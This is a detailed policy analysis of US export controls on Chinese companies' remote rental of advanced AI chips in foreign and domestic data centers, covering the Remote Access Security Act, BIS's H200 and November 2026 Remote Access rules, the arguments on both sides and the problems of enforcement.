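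Before issuing such a rule, the Commerce Department would have to tell two congressional committees what risk the rule addressed, how it would address that risk and what it might cost the American economy. The committees could not veto the rule, but Congress would get some warning, even though ECRA lets BIS issue rules without first publishing a draft for comment.

### From the House to the Senate

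The House passed the 2024 version as part of a package of bills on China. It died in the Senate when that Congress ended, and Lawler introduced a new version in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. On January 12, 2026, the full House passed it 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's tracking page for the bill, *Remote Access Security Act*.

The Senate already had its own version, *S. 3519* (2025), sponsored by Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The Senate sent both bills to its Banking Committee. Another tracker, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, showed no action on the House bill between January 13 and June 2026, and there is no sign of a Senate vote since.

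The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, does not seem to object to the aim. On December 3, 2026, at the hearing where Jensen Huang testified, Scott described reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and said this "cannot be tolerated" (Hendrix). The same day, he agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that Congress was on track to pass the three bills within days.

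The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act concerns the location of chips, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. The Remote Access Security Act is separate from these three bills. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it a third time.

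In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said China should not be able to avoid the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy." But ordinary commercial training on rented chips was legal, so a provider would have had no misuse to report in most known cases. A provider might also hesitate to report a customer that supplied most of its revenue.

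### Whether BIS needed a new law

Lawler told the House that controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access. This was true of BIS's rules as written, but BIS had more power than it was using. When an export needs a license, BIS can approve it on condition that the buyer does not let certain people use the item. BIS had set such a condition in its 2006 exception for powerful computers, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have applied the same method to cloud providers.

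Tan therefore concludes that BIS could already restrict rentals in foreign data centers that used American chips. But BIS can attach a condition only to a shipment it regulates, and it did not require a license to send H100s to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia. To restrict rentals there, it would first have had to require licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia, including those to data centers with no Chinese customers. The Remote Access Security Act would allow a narrower rule, under which a provider could still import the chips freely but would need permission to rent them to a Chinese company.

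Conditions also do little about chips a provider already has. If the chips arrived without a restriction on remote users, BIS cannot easily add one later. It could threaten to block the provider's future purchases, but the threat works only while the provider still wants American chips.

The law made it much harder to control rentals of chips inside the United States. Selling chips to a domestic data center is not an export, so there is no export license that could restrict the data center's customers, and BIS's power over US persons was a doubtful basis for banning ordinary commercial rentals. The act would cover these chips because they are under US jurisdiction wherever the customer is.

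BIS therefore needed a new law to impose a general control on rentals in the United States, but probably not to impose one on rentals abroad. In November 2026 it restricted foreign data centers under its existing power over the chips they import. Congress could still have made BIS's position more secure by explicitly authorizing it to control remote access, because providers could then no longer have relied on the old advice that they were only selling a service.

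### The H200 rule

Three days after the House vote, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into effect its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule ended the presumption that BIS would deny licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. BIS would now consider each application on its merits if the chip had a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

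The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it is well within both limits. The rule's other example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900, which suggests BIS chose the TPP limit to fit that chip. Blackwell chips are far above that limit.

The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. While the chips are in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that they are no more powerful than the application states.

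BIS also capped the total computing power of each chip model exported to China at half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States since the model's launch. To export the 400,000 or more H200s that Beijing reportedly approved, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 800,000 to American customers. The seller must also certify that its exports to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.

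Further conditions concern remote users. The buyer must explain how it checks its customers, and the seller must pass this explanation to BIS. The seller must also list any intended cloud customers located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. The buyer may not rent the chips to organizations on the Entity List, to military or military intelligence users, or for work on weapons of mass destruction. If it rents out the chips, it must also promise not to give model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

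An ordinary Chinese company could still rent the chips. If Alibaba imported H200s for its cloud business, for example, it could rent them to a shopping website in Shanghai but not to the People's Liberation Army. BIS would depend on Alibaba to tell the truth about its customers, and American officials would presumably need Beijing's permission to visit the data center.

The rule also had some odd results. A provider in Beijing with licensed H200s had to screen its remote users, while a Malaysian-owned provider with more powerful Blackwell chips had no general duty to do so. Because BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, ByteDance was more likely to get a license for H200s in Beijing than in Johor.

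Tan wrote four months later that BIS had not historically used its power to restrict cloud services through conditions on chip exports. The H200 rule imposed such conditions, but only on chips exported to China or Macau. BIS could have applied similar conditions to a data center in Malaysia once it required a license for the chips.

### Arguments for control

Bill Huizenga, who chaired a House subcommittee hearing on the subject, made the simplest argument for controlling rentals: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Tan notes that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need a chip on site, but rented chips are good enough to train leading models and analyze intelligence. It makes little sense for the government to restrict chips because of what they can compute but ignore who uses them.

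One reply is that a provider can end a rental, though this matters little to a customer that needs the chips for a single training run. Supporters of the argument from consistency also rarely mention that it would not require the United States to stop Chinese companies from renting H200s, because those companies have been able to buy H200s with a license since January 2026. The argument is much stronger for Blackwell chips, which they could only rent.

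Supporters also argue that controlling rented chips would slow Chinese AI developers, who rented about a third of their computing power in early 2026 by ChinaTalk's central estimate. Tan reports some doubt about how much any single customer gains, and argues that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips were enough to adjust a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on fewer and weaker chips, so Tan is wrong about training a new model, at least for models of that size. The largest models need far more chips, but Tencent and ByteDance have rented much larger clusters than INF Tech's.

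Some supporters also argue that American developers have invested billions of dollars in their models, and that Chinese competitors that train on the same chips may be able to sell similar models for less. That commercial concern would be a reason to want the controls, but it does not obviously meet the act's test, which requires a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The last main argument for controlling rented chips is that it would strengthen the United States in negotiations with China. The Trump administration has already traded export controls for concessions, as when it suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for China suspending its controls on rare earths. But permission to buy H200s is worth less to Beijing if Chinese companies can rent better chips in Malaysia. Tan argues that blocking such rentals would make the H200 licenses more valuable, and that BIS could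 use the new power as a threat without issuing a rule.

Treating the control as something to trade is hard to reconcile with the national security argument for it. If remote access helps the Chinese military, the United States should not restore it in exchange for magnets. If the control is mainly for bargaining, providers and their customers may expect the next deal to remove it, so they may make only temporary changes.

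### Arguments against control

Opponents of control argue that a Chinese developer may reveal more about its progress by training on rented American machines than by training on its own. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers have the technical means to monitor their customers' work, though they generally say they do not. Heim and Egan made a related argument in 2023 for checking customers instead of banning them.

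The argument is much stronger for data centers in the United States than for those abroad. Indosat and Datasection are not American companies, so Washington has less access to their records and cannot simply order them to stop serving a customer. Tan warns that a control on foreign data centers alone could push Chinese companies into American ones. That might be an improvement from an intelligence point of view. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects China's spending on computing in American data centers to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026, according to Rogelberg.

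A second objection is that control would help the Chinese chip industry. If foreign data centers have to investigate every customer to use Nvidia's chips, some may switch to Huawei's. Tan cites a forecast that the Southeast Asian market for data center space will grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, so a switch there could matter.

For now, Chinese manufacturers have very few AI chips to export, and a provider that wants to serve the best-paying customers needs Nvidia chips. The objection will become stronger as Chinese production grows. It is also stronger against a rule that burdens every customer than against one that a provider can satisfy by turning away a few large Chinese companies.

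The harm to allies and cloud companies is a stronger objection. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, much of it for Chinese customers. If Washington restricted who could use machines in these countries, the host countries would lose business and have to accept American rules on whom their companies could serve. BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware controls, so cloud providers would have to do most of the checking and pay for it.

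A narrower rule would be less burdensome. Tan suggests starting with strict customer checks for organizations on the Entity List and their affiliates, auditing customers that use more than a set amount of computing, and reviewing licenses only for clusters large enough to train leading models. BIS could also limit the rule to chips it bars China from buying, which would exempt ordinary storage and video streaming. But shell companies and high thresholds would weaken these checks, as they would have weakened the ones BIS proposed in 2024.

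China might also retaliate. It makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need, and it restricted rare earths in 2025. In July 2026 Beijing called the three bills that Congress later attached to the defense bill a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The risk is hard to measure because China's 2025 restrictions came after large American tariffs as well as the Affiliates Rule, so they do not show how it would respond to a rule on cloud services alone.

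Finally, Tan presents an argument for waiting. If Chinese AI became much more threatening, the United States could quickly remove much of the computing power behind it by cutting off rentals. It could do this only once, because Chinese companies would then avoid depending on American chips again, so acting early would waste the surprise for a small gain.

But BIS could limit rentals without banning them, then lower the limit over time, as it has repeatedly tightened the hardware controls since 2022. Waiting also helps Chinese companies, which keep every model they train on rented chips before a cutoff. The threat of a cutoff will weaken as Chinese chips improve.

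### Nvidia's position

Nvidia makes money from Chinese rentals indirectly, by selling chips to the providers. Its official argument for selling widely is strategic. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology." On this view, a Chinese developer who rents Nvidia's chips keeps writing software for them and has less reason to help Huawei build an alternative.

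During questioning on December 3, 2026, Senator Katie Britt asked whether a Chinese company gained less by remotely using chips in Singapore than by possessing them. Huang replied that there was largely no difference, and added that remote access was not a loophole but "a feature of the last policy," which "had wisdom in it." IANS's *Huang tells Senate there is 'largely no difference'* (2026) reports that he expected a change to bring both benefits and "dis-benefits," and that he called "decoupling," the separation of the American and Chinese technology industries, the main danger.

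Huang was right that the government knew about remote access and chose not to stop it, and the Diffusion Rule would have explicitly allowed some of it. Tan also suspects that the long inaction had a strategic purpose. But BIS had asked for advice on the problem in 2023 and proposed customer checks a few months later. It therefore seems more likely that the government could not agree on a remedy than that it designed the rules to permit rentals.

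Huang's answer to Britt also weakens the case for leaving rentals unregulated. If using a chip remotely is as good as having it, controlling shipments achieves little while rentals remain legal. At the hearing, Huang called the November rule "a step in the right direction" and said more would be needed.

Senator McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate version of the act, pressed Huang on how much Nvidia knew about the users of its chips. McCormick said that Nvidia's revenue in Singapore had grown from $2 billion to $23 billion in two years, and that a good part of this came from remote access. Huang said he did not believe Nvidia knew of any users on the Entity List. He then admitted that Nvidia had no system for identifying end users, and told another senator that a chip company could hardly identify users several layers down the supply chain.

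Nvidia has begun to require some customers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its chips after a customer has passed them on. This could help expose smuggling but not remote rental, because a chip rented to a company in Beijing stays where it is supposed to be. To identify the renter, Nvidia would need information from the cloud provider. Nvidia's reported quota on cloud partners' Chinese business already depends on providers knowing which of their customers are Chinese.

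## November 2026: the Remote Access Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on rented chips while the Remote Access Security Act was still pending in the Senate. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), known as the Remote Access Rule, took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. It also requires licenses for chips going to five more countries, tightens the checks on chip factories' customers, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

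BIS issued the Remote Access Rule as an interim final rule, so it applied immediately but BIS can still revise it. The public can comment until January 19, 2027. The text mostly refers to artificial intelligence as "super intelligence" or "SI" because an executive order told agencies to use that term.

### A control on how the chip is used

BIS added an end-use control, section 744.24 of the EAR, which resembles its 2022 control on chips for Chinese supercomputers. Renting out a computer is still a service rather than an export, but a company now needs permission to ship, resell or reassign chips for that purpose. BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls," because Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries already needed a license to buy the same chips.

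Suppose a Malaysian-owned company in Johor orders 2,000 H100s from a server maker in California and plans to rent half of them to Alibaba. The new control covers both the chips, which fall under 3A090, and the servers, which fall under 4A090. (It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately, according to Morrison Foerster.) The shipment to Malaysia is an export, so BIS can require a license for it. The rental would give Alibaba about 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit of 12 million, so the server maker needs a license if it knows about the plan.

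The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. These checks go beyond the license requirement, which applies only if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A Singaporean customer with a Chinese minority shareholder should prompt questions, but the shareholding alone does not trigger the license requirement.

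The control covers "direct or indirect access," so a provider cannot avoid it by dealing with a middleman. Tencent used Datasection's chips in Osaka through a third party, and ByteDance rented from Nscale through a subsidiary in Singapore. Both arrangements would now need a license if they exceeded the limit and the supplier knew that Tencent or ByteDance was the real customer.

The EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods if American content is a small enough share of their value. According to Morrison Foerster, that exemption does not apply once anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use, so a server maker outside the United States cannot rely on it to avoid the control.

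The customer's purpose matters much less under Section 744.24 than it did under earlier rules. BIS's May 2025 policy statement covered only military purposes, and the AI Diffusion Rule's cloud conditions covered only very large training runs. Section 744.24 covers both training and running models. This suits providers, who can count a customer's chips more easily than they can check what the customer uses them for.

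The rule allows these rentals with approval from BIS, which will review applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial BIS still applies when Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy advanced chips. A ByteDance subsidiary in Johor might therefore have a better chance of getting approval to rent a rack of Blackwell chips than to buy one.

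### The limit of 12 million TPP

The limit is on "aggregate TPP," the combined computing power of the chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3

A provider can therefore supply up to 758 H100s without a license. The table gives the equivalent limits for other chips, based on Nvidia's published speeds for calculations that don't skip zeros.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit |
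|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 333 |
| Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack | 40,000 | 300 |
| Blackwell chip in a GB300 rack | 60,000 | 200 |

The GB300's high score comes from its speed on 4-bit numbers. It performs 15,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, and 15,000 × 4 is 60,000. At 8 bits it performs 5,000 trillion, which gives 40,000, but the formula uses the highest result. ChinaTalk compares chips by their 8-bit speed, so it would count a GB300 chip as about 2.5 H100s, while BIS's formula counts it as 3.8. A customer who needs 8-bit or 16-bit calculations therefore gets less useful computing power within the limit from GB300s than from H100s.

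Most of the large rentals reported in the press are far above the limit. The table below assumes that Tencent uses all of Datasection's chips in Osaka, though it may use only some of them. The table also includes DeepSeek's own cluster and the two 2024 tenders for comparison.

| Rental or cluster | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Osaka | up to 15,000 B200s | 540 million | up to 45 |
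| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 in GB200 racks | 92 million | 7.7 |
| ByteDance, Norway | just over 2,000 B200s | 72 million | 6 |
| DeepSeek's V3 cluster | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| USTC tender | 4,000 A100s | 20 million | 1.7 |
| SUSTech tender | 8 A100s | 40,000 | 0.003 |

INF Tech could keep four of its 32 racks without a license, and Tencent could keep 333 chips in Osaka. A university that wants one server for a research group is unaffected.

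The limit is much stricter than those BIS had considered before. The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly exception for small orders was more than twice as large. In May 2025, BIS advised extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more, but 758 H100s need only about one megawatt.

A customer using 758 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed would take about 18 weeks to do as much computing as DeepSeek needed to train V3. A startup could do this nearly three times a year without anyone having to apply for a license. But V3 dates from 2024, and developers now use far more computing for their largest models.

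TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long a customer uses them. Unless BIS adds a time element, a provider that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company for a weekend needs a license, while one that rents out 750 for five years does not. The old threshold of 10^26 operations instead counted the total work done in a training run. At 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach it.

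The limit also applies across "linked data centers," so dividing a cluster between two buildings does not necessarily avoid it. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Large cloud companies connect their sites this way. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

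The rule is less clear about whose use counts toward the 12 million. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese parent and in others to "companies." If the limit applies to each customer, a data center could rent 750 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese startups. If it applies to all Chinese customers together, the ten startups would have to share 758. The second reading better fits BIS's stated aim of controlling data centers that supply "significant volumes of compute." But a provider with many small Chinese customers has good reason to ask BIS to clarify this during the comment period.

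### Chips that are already abroad

BIS applied the control to later changes of use as well as new shipments, because a rule on new shipments alone would have missed the hundreds of thousands of chips Chinese companies were already renting. For example, a data center that imported chips for European customers cannot start providing more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company until its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, gets a license. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even to a company that took no part in the original purchase, such as one that bought the servers second-hand.

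Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit when the rule came out have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions." BIS must grant the license by then, so providers also depend on it to decide quickly. The comment period ends only four weeks before the deadline, which leaves BIS little time to change the limit before providers have to act on it. The rule also gives shipments already on their way a conditional 30-day allowance.

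BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems," the programs that choose which products or videos to show each user. It reasoned that they "do not pose the same national security threat." The exemption means that online shops and social media companies, including Chinese ones with many foreign users, don't have to move their ordinary business.

It also makes the customer's use of the chips relevant again, which the rest of the rule mostly avoids. ByteDance recommends videos to TikTok's users and trains language models, and it can use the same Nvidia chips for both. A provider could ask ByteDance to promise in writing that it will use a cluster only for recommendations. To check the promise, the provider would have to either get access to the customer's software or carefully analyze traffic and usage patterns, and a customer could move a few thousand chips from one task to the other overnight.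 How much this matters depends on the evidence BIS demands.

### Whether a new customer is a transfer

BIS can control a chip already in Malaysia only if something happens to it that counts as an export, reexport or in-country transfer. The chip stays where it is when a data center takes on a Chinese customer, so BIS relies on the fact that a change in a chip's use or user can be an in-country transfer.

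A provider could answer that neither has changed. It still owns and operates the chip and uses it to run a commercial cloud. The 2009 letter supports this view, because in it BIS treated the customer as someone who receives a service. On that reasoning, replacing a German customer with a Chinese one is ordinary business.

BIS has a stronger argument that the use changed than that the user changed. Section 744.24 defines the controlled use by whom the data center serves, so a data center that starts serving Alibaba on a large scale starts a new use under the rule. Arguing that Alibaba had become the chip's new user would contradict the 2009 letter and imply that every new cloud customer abroad involves a transfer, including a Malaysian bakery that rents a server for its website. Most of those transfers would need no license, but the theory would apply far beyond AI chips.

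Either argument is harder to apply to rentals that began before the rule. A data center that served Tencent on November 18 and was still serving it on November 20 has not changed what it does. That may be why BIS threatens such providers with future export restrictions instead of calling the continued service a violation. The threat is still serious for a company that plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, but much less so for one that has all the chips it wants.

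Lawyers dispute what BIS said in the rule about whether earlier rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements "significant but contestable." Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* takes the traditional view, based on the letters of 2009 and 2014, that before November 2026 the controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in restricted countries.

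The record mostly supports Wiley. In the same document, BIS writes that it is establishing "new controls," which would have been unnecessary if the old ones already covered ordinary rentals. In 2023, it also asked the public how it might regulate such rentals. Some earlier rentals may still have been illegal for other reasons, for example if the provider had a hidden Chinese parent company or knew that the customer worked for military intelligence.

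The existing headquarters rule could also be read to cover chips that a provider buys specifically to serve one Chinese customer, because BIS describes it as covering chips supplied "for" companies with Chinese parents. On that reading, the sale to Indosat could be a violation, since Indosat reportedly bought its racks only after the server maker had lined up INF Tech to use them. That argument would be hard to win, because BIS explained the rule in 2023 as a restriction on Chinese companies' own overseas data centers, and its May 2025 guidance treated other providers' Chinese customers as a red flag.

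The dispute affects whether providers cooperate. A provider has to apply for a license to continue an existing service, and in doing so it discloses the rental to BIS. If BIS might treat the earlier months as a violation, the provider's lawyers could advise it to end the contract quietly. BIS would then lose the information that licensing is meant to provide.

### Five countries and the chip factories

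The second part of the rule requires suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who the data center's customers are. BIS explains that these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

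Four of the five countries are in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies rent many of their chips and where prosecutors say several smuggling rings operated. The choice of Brazil is harder to explain from the public cases. BIS also restored the older license requirements for countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, which the AI Diffusion Rule had merged into its worldwide requirement.

Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the requirement for the five countries, as long as someone reports the shipments. Morrison Foerster says the exporter or another supplier of the chips must do this. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the reports are monthly.

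The two license requirements work independently. Oracle can import chips to Johor without a country license because it is American, but it needs a license under section 744.24 to keep renting a large cluster there to ByteDance. Datasection, which is Japanese, needs a license to import chips for its planned cluster in Bangkok even if it never has a Chinese customer. An American provider that serves only European customers from Malaysia now has less paperwork and less risk of refusal than a non-American provider doing the same. Malaysian and Japanese companies may reasonably see that as a commercial advantage for their American competitors.

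A license requirement for all chips going to Malaysia lets BIS officials ask about a data center's owners, customers and security before the chips arrive. Under the end-use control in section 744.24 alone, a supplier that doesn't know of any Chinese customer can ship the chips without notifying BIS. But the license requirement burdens every buyer in the country, including hospitals and banks that want chips for their own use.

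The third part of the rule covers chips that companies design themselves. A Chinese developer that cannot rent Nvidia chips might try to have its own chips made abroad, or order them through a front customer, as Huawei allegedly did with Sophgo. If a chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent is in a country to which exporting advanced chips requires a license, the new rule gives chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the January 2025 presumption that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a.

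This connects the factory checks to the list of countries. Singapore and Malaysia are now on the list, so a factory has to be more careful with a designer in Singapore than it had to be in October 2026. A Chinese company that set up a design firm in Singapore to get around the 2025 checks would find it harder to place an order. So would an honest Singaporean designer of car chips, which would have a stronger reason to seek BIS's approval as a designer.

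### Authorship and reception

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the rule's text to the National Security Council and the Treasury Department and says the agency acted on their instructions. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described the work as the Commerce Department's own, citing two people familiar with the process.

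The rule's authorship probably makes little difference to its legal force, since BIS issued it under its own regulations. It could matter more in practice, because BIS has to interpret a text that other departments drafted, answer questions about phrases such as "an entity," and decide license applications for which the rule gives little guidance. The press release also makes BIS appear to have lost some control of its own policy.

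BIS released the rule days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed. (He was back in the job when he testified to the Senate in December.) Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably ended an argument inside the government about whether to issue the rule, but it cannot be the whole reason for it. BIS's enforcement staff had been mapping Chinese rentals since the summer, as Stanciuc reported in August, and lawyers had long expected such a rule.

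The new control concerns data centers that are outside arms-embargoed nations but have customers from them. Some early coverage misdescribed the rule. A summary of Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, refers to chip sales to data centers "in arms-embargoed nations," but those sales already needed a license.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as "an important step." In his statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he added that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." BIS's case-by-case review is less strict than that. Huang also supported the rule in his Senate testimony, although Nvidia sells chips to many of the providers the rule affects.

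Law firms told their clients to check who their customers were and to consider objecting. Morrison Foerster suggested commenting in particular on the limit and on how BIS adds up linked data centers, and warned of major consequences for many industries. Providers with one large Chinese customer have the most to lose. Nscale, for example, depends so heavily on ByteDance that it could lose most of its business if BIS refused a license.

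The five countries have to weigh the loss of data center investment against what Washington might do if they resist. BIS wrote that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and might respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It could also put companies on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving exports. Import restrictions are an unusual threat in a chip rule because they would punish a country's other exporters for what its data centers do, and Malaysia and Thailand sell a great deal to the United States besides computing power.

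China's Commerce Ministry warned on November 17 of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The dates give both sides room to bargain. The Affiliates Rule was suspended as part of the truce over rare earths, and the latest extension of that suspension ends on January 10, 2027, more than five weeks before any existing rental needs a license. BIS could also settle a dispute by approving more license applications, without repealing anything.

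Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, places American technology controls between a deal with China and serious enforcement, and considers a middle path more likely than either. Case-by-case review suits a middle path but would be a poor basis for long-term policy, because a provider in Jakarta cannot plan a data center around licenses that depend on the state of trade talks.

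### Data centers in the United States

The largest remaining legal gap is inside the United States. BIS writes that the control applies to data centers "wherever located," but section 744.24 still applies only when there is an export, reexport or in-country transfer. When Nvidia sells chips to a data center in Virginia, there is none. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS refers to "overseas data centers," which describes the control's effect more accurately.

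Chinese companies can use American data centers by renting from an American cloud company or by building their own sites through subsidiaries, according to Rogelberg. Building their own sites gives them more control, since no provider can end the contract. They could not legally move the chips to China, but they could send the results of their work there over the network.

The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that this gap already provides about 13 percent of China's remote access to American chips, mostly to ByteDance. The center expects ByteDance to be renting 60,000 top Blackwell chips, which together would have roughly 300 times the computing power that a foreign data center can supply without a license. Even 10,000 chips, the center's low estimate, would be about 50 times the limit.

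These figures may overstate how much the gap helps Chinese AI developers. ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent of TikTok's American business, as Rogelberg points out, and some of the chips may serve that business instead of training models. Recommending videos is also the kind of work that BIS exempted abroad. Nobody outside the companies seems to know how ByteDance divides the chips between TikTok and model training.

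The rule gives other Chinese companies a reason to follow ByteDance. A company that loses its cluster in Osaka can look for one in Oregon, where its provider needs no export license. Moving there would expose the company to closer American surveillance, which Tan thinks is one reason Chinese companies have so far preferred third countries. They might accept the surveillance if the alternative is having no Blackwell chips.

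The government is still in an awkward position, because it now restricts a Malaysian company from selling a service that an American company can sell to the same customer. Foreign governments will notice this difference, which makes the rule easier to portray as protection for American cloud companies. BIS probably cannot remove the difference without the Remote Access Security Act or some other new authority. The subject could come up when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appears before the Senate Banking Committee, which he was due to do on December 17, 2026.

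### Smaller rentals, hidden owners and other countries

A Chinese company can also keep renting chips abroad by using several providers, each below the limit. To replace all 15,000 of Datasection's chips in Osaka, Tencent would need 46 data centers, nearly all of them supplying the maximum, while INF Tech would need eight. This would be tedious for a startup. It would be impractical for a large company that wants to train a leading model, because chips in different cities exchange data much more slowly than chips in one building.

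Running a finished model is much easier to divide among data centers, because each can hold its own copy of the weights and handle its own share of the queries with little need to communicate with the others. Ten providers could legally supply 7,580 H100s, if the customer could find ten that were willing, and each might know only about its own contract. BIS's definition of linked data centers covers sites that work as a unified whole, but BIS will have to decide whether two unrelated providers' data centers become linked when the customer connects them itself.

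The limit also depends on knowing who the customer is. If a Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s through a Singapore subsidiary with a local director, the supplier may find no trace of the parent. A supplier that asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies does not have the knowledge that triggers the license requirement. The customer or provider that lied may have broken the law, but BIS first has to discover the lie.

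The Megaspeed case shows how long it can take to trace a chip buyer's ownership. Kondi had to combine corporate records with trade data to study the ownership behind Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of chip imports. By then, American investigators had spent about two years on the company, with the help of Nvidia's sales records and an inspection. A server maker deciding whether to accept an order has days or weeks and can demand documents only from its customer.

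Moving a rental from Malaysia to a country such as Norway or Japan avoids the second license requirement but not section 744.24, which applies in all three. A British-owned provider can still import B200s to Norway without asking BIS for a license, and BIS would learn about a Chinese customer only if someone in the supply chain reported it. Pilz expects smugglers to shift toward Japan, Taiwan and Europe, and they would have the same reason to go there as a Chinese customer whose parent company is well hidden.

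The demand is unlikely to disappear. Rogelberg reports that SemiAnalysis, after the rule came out, expected Chinese cloud companies' leasing of overseas data centers to double between 2026 and 2029. This growth would not necessarily break the rule, since the leased buildings may hold Chinese chips or small clusters, but the forecast suggests that these companies were not planning to withdraw to China.

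### Enforcement

BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its controls and already struggled to track hardware shipments. It now also has to decide applications from existing providers within 90 days, process licenses for five more countries and read the monthly reports on American companies' shipments. If it is slow, honest providers will lose customers while they wait, and dishonest ones will have an excuse to carry on.

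Remote use is also harder to inspect than smuggling. BIS agents looking for smuggled servers in a warehouse can count the machines and compare serial numbers. A data center that illegally rents its chips to a Chinese company will pass that inspection because every chip is where it should be. To find the violation, officials would need contracts, payment records and logs of who connected to the machines. Those records belong to foreign companies, and BIS may need help from their governments to get them. Kondi found that buyers of restricted chips had already exploited poor coordination between countries.

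The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has two advantages in enforcing the rule. Large rentals are hard to hide, because a data center with thousands of Blackwell chips needs a great deal of power, money and staff, and journalists have found several. Foreign providers also want to keep buying American chips, so many will obey the rule even if BIS is unlikely to catch them. If BIS attaches conditions to new licenses, it can model them on its January 2026 rule on H200s, which made sellers describe how their customers screen remote users.

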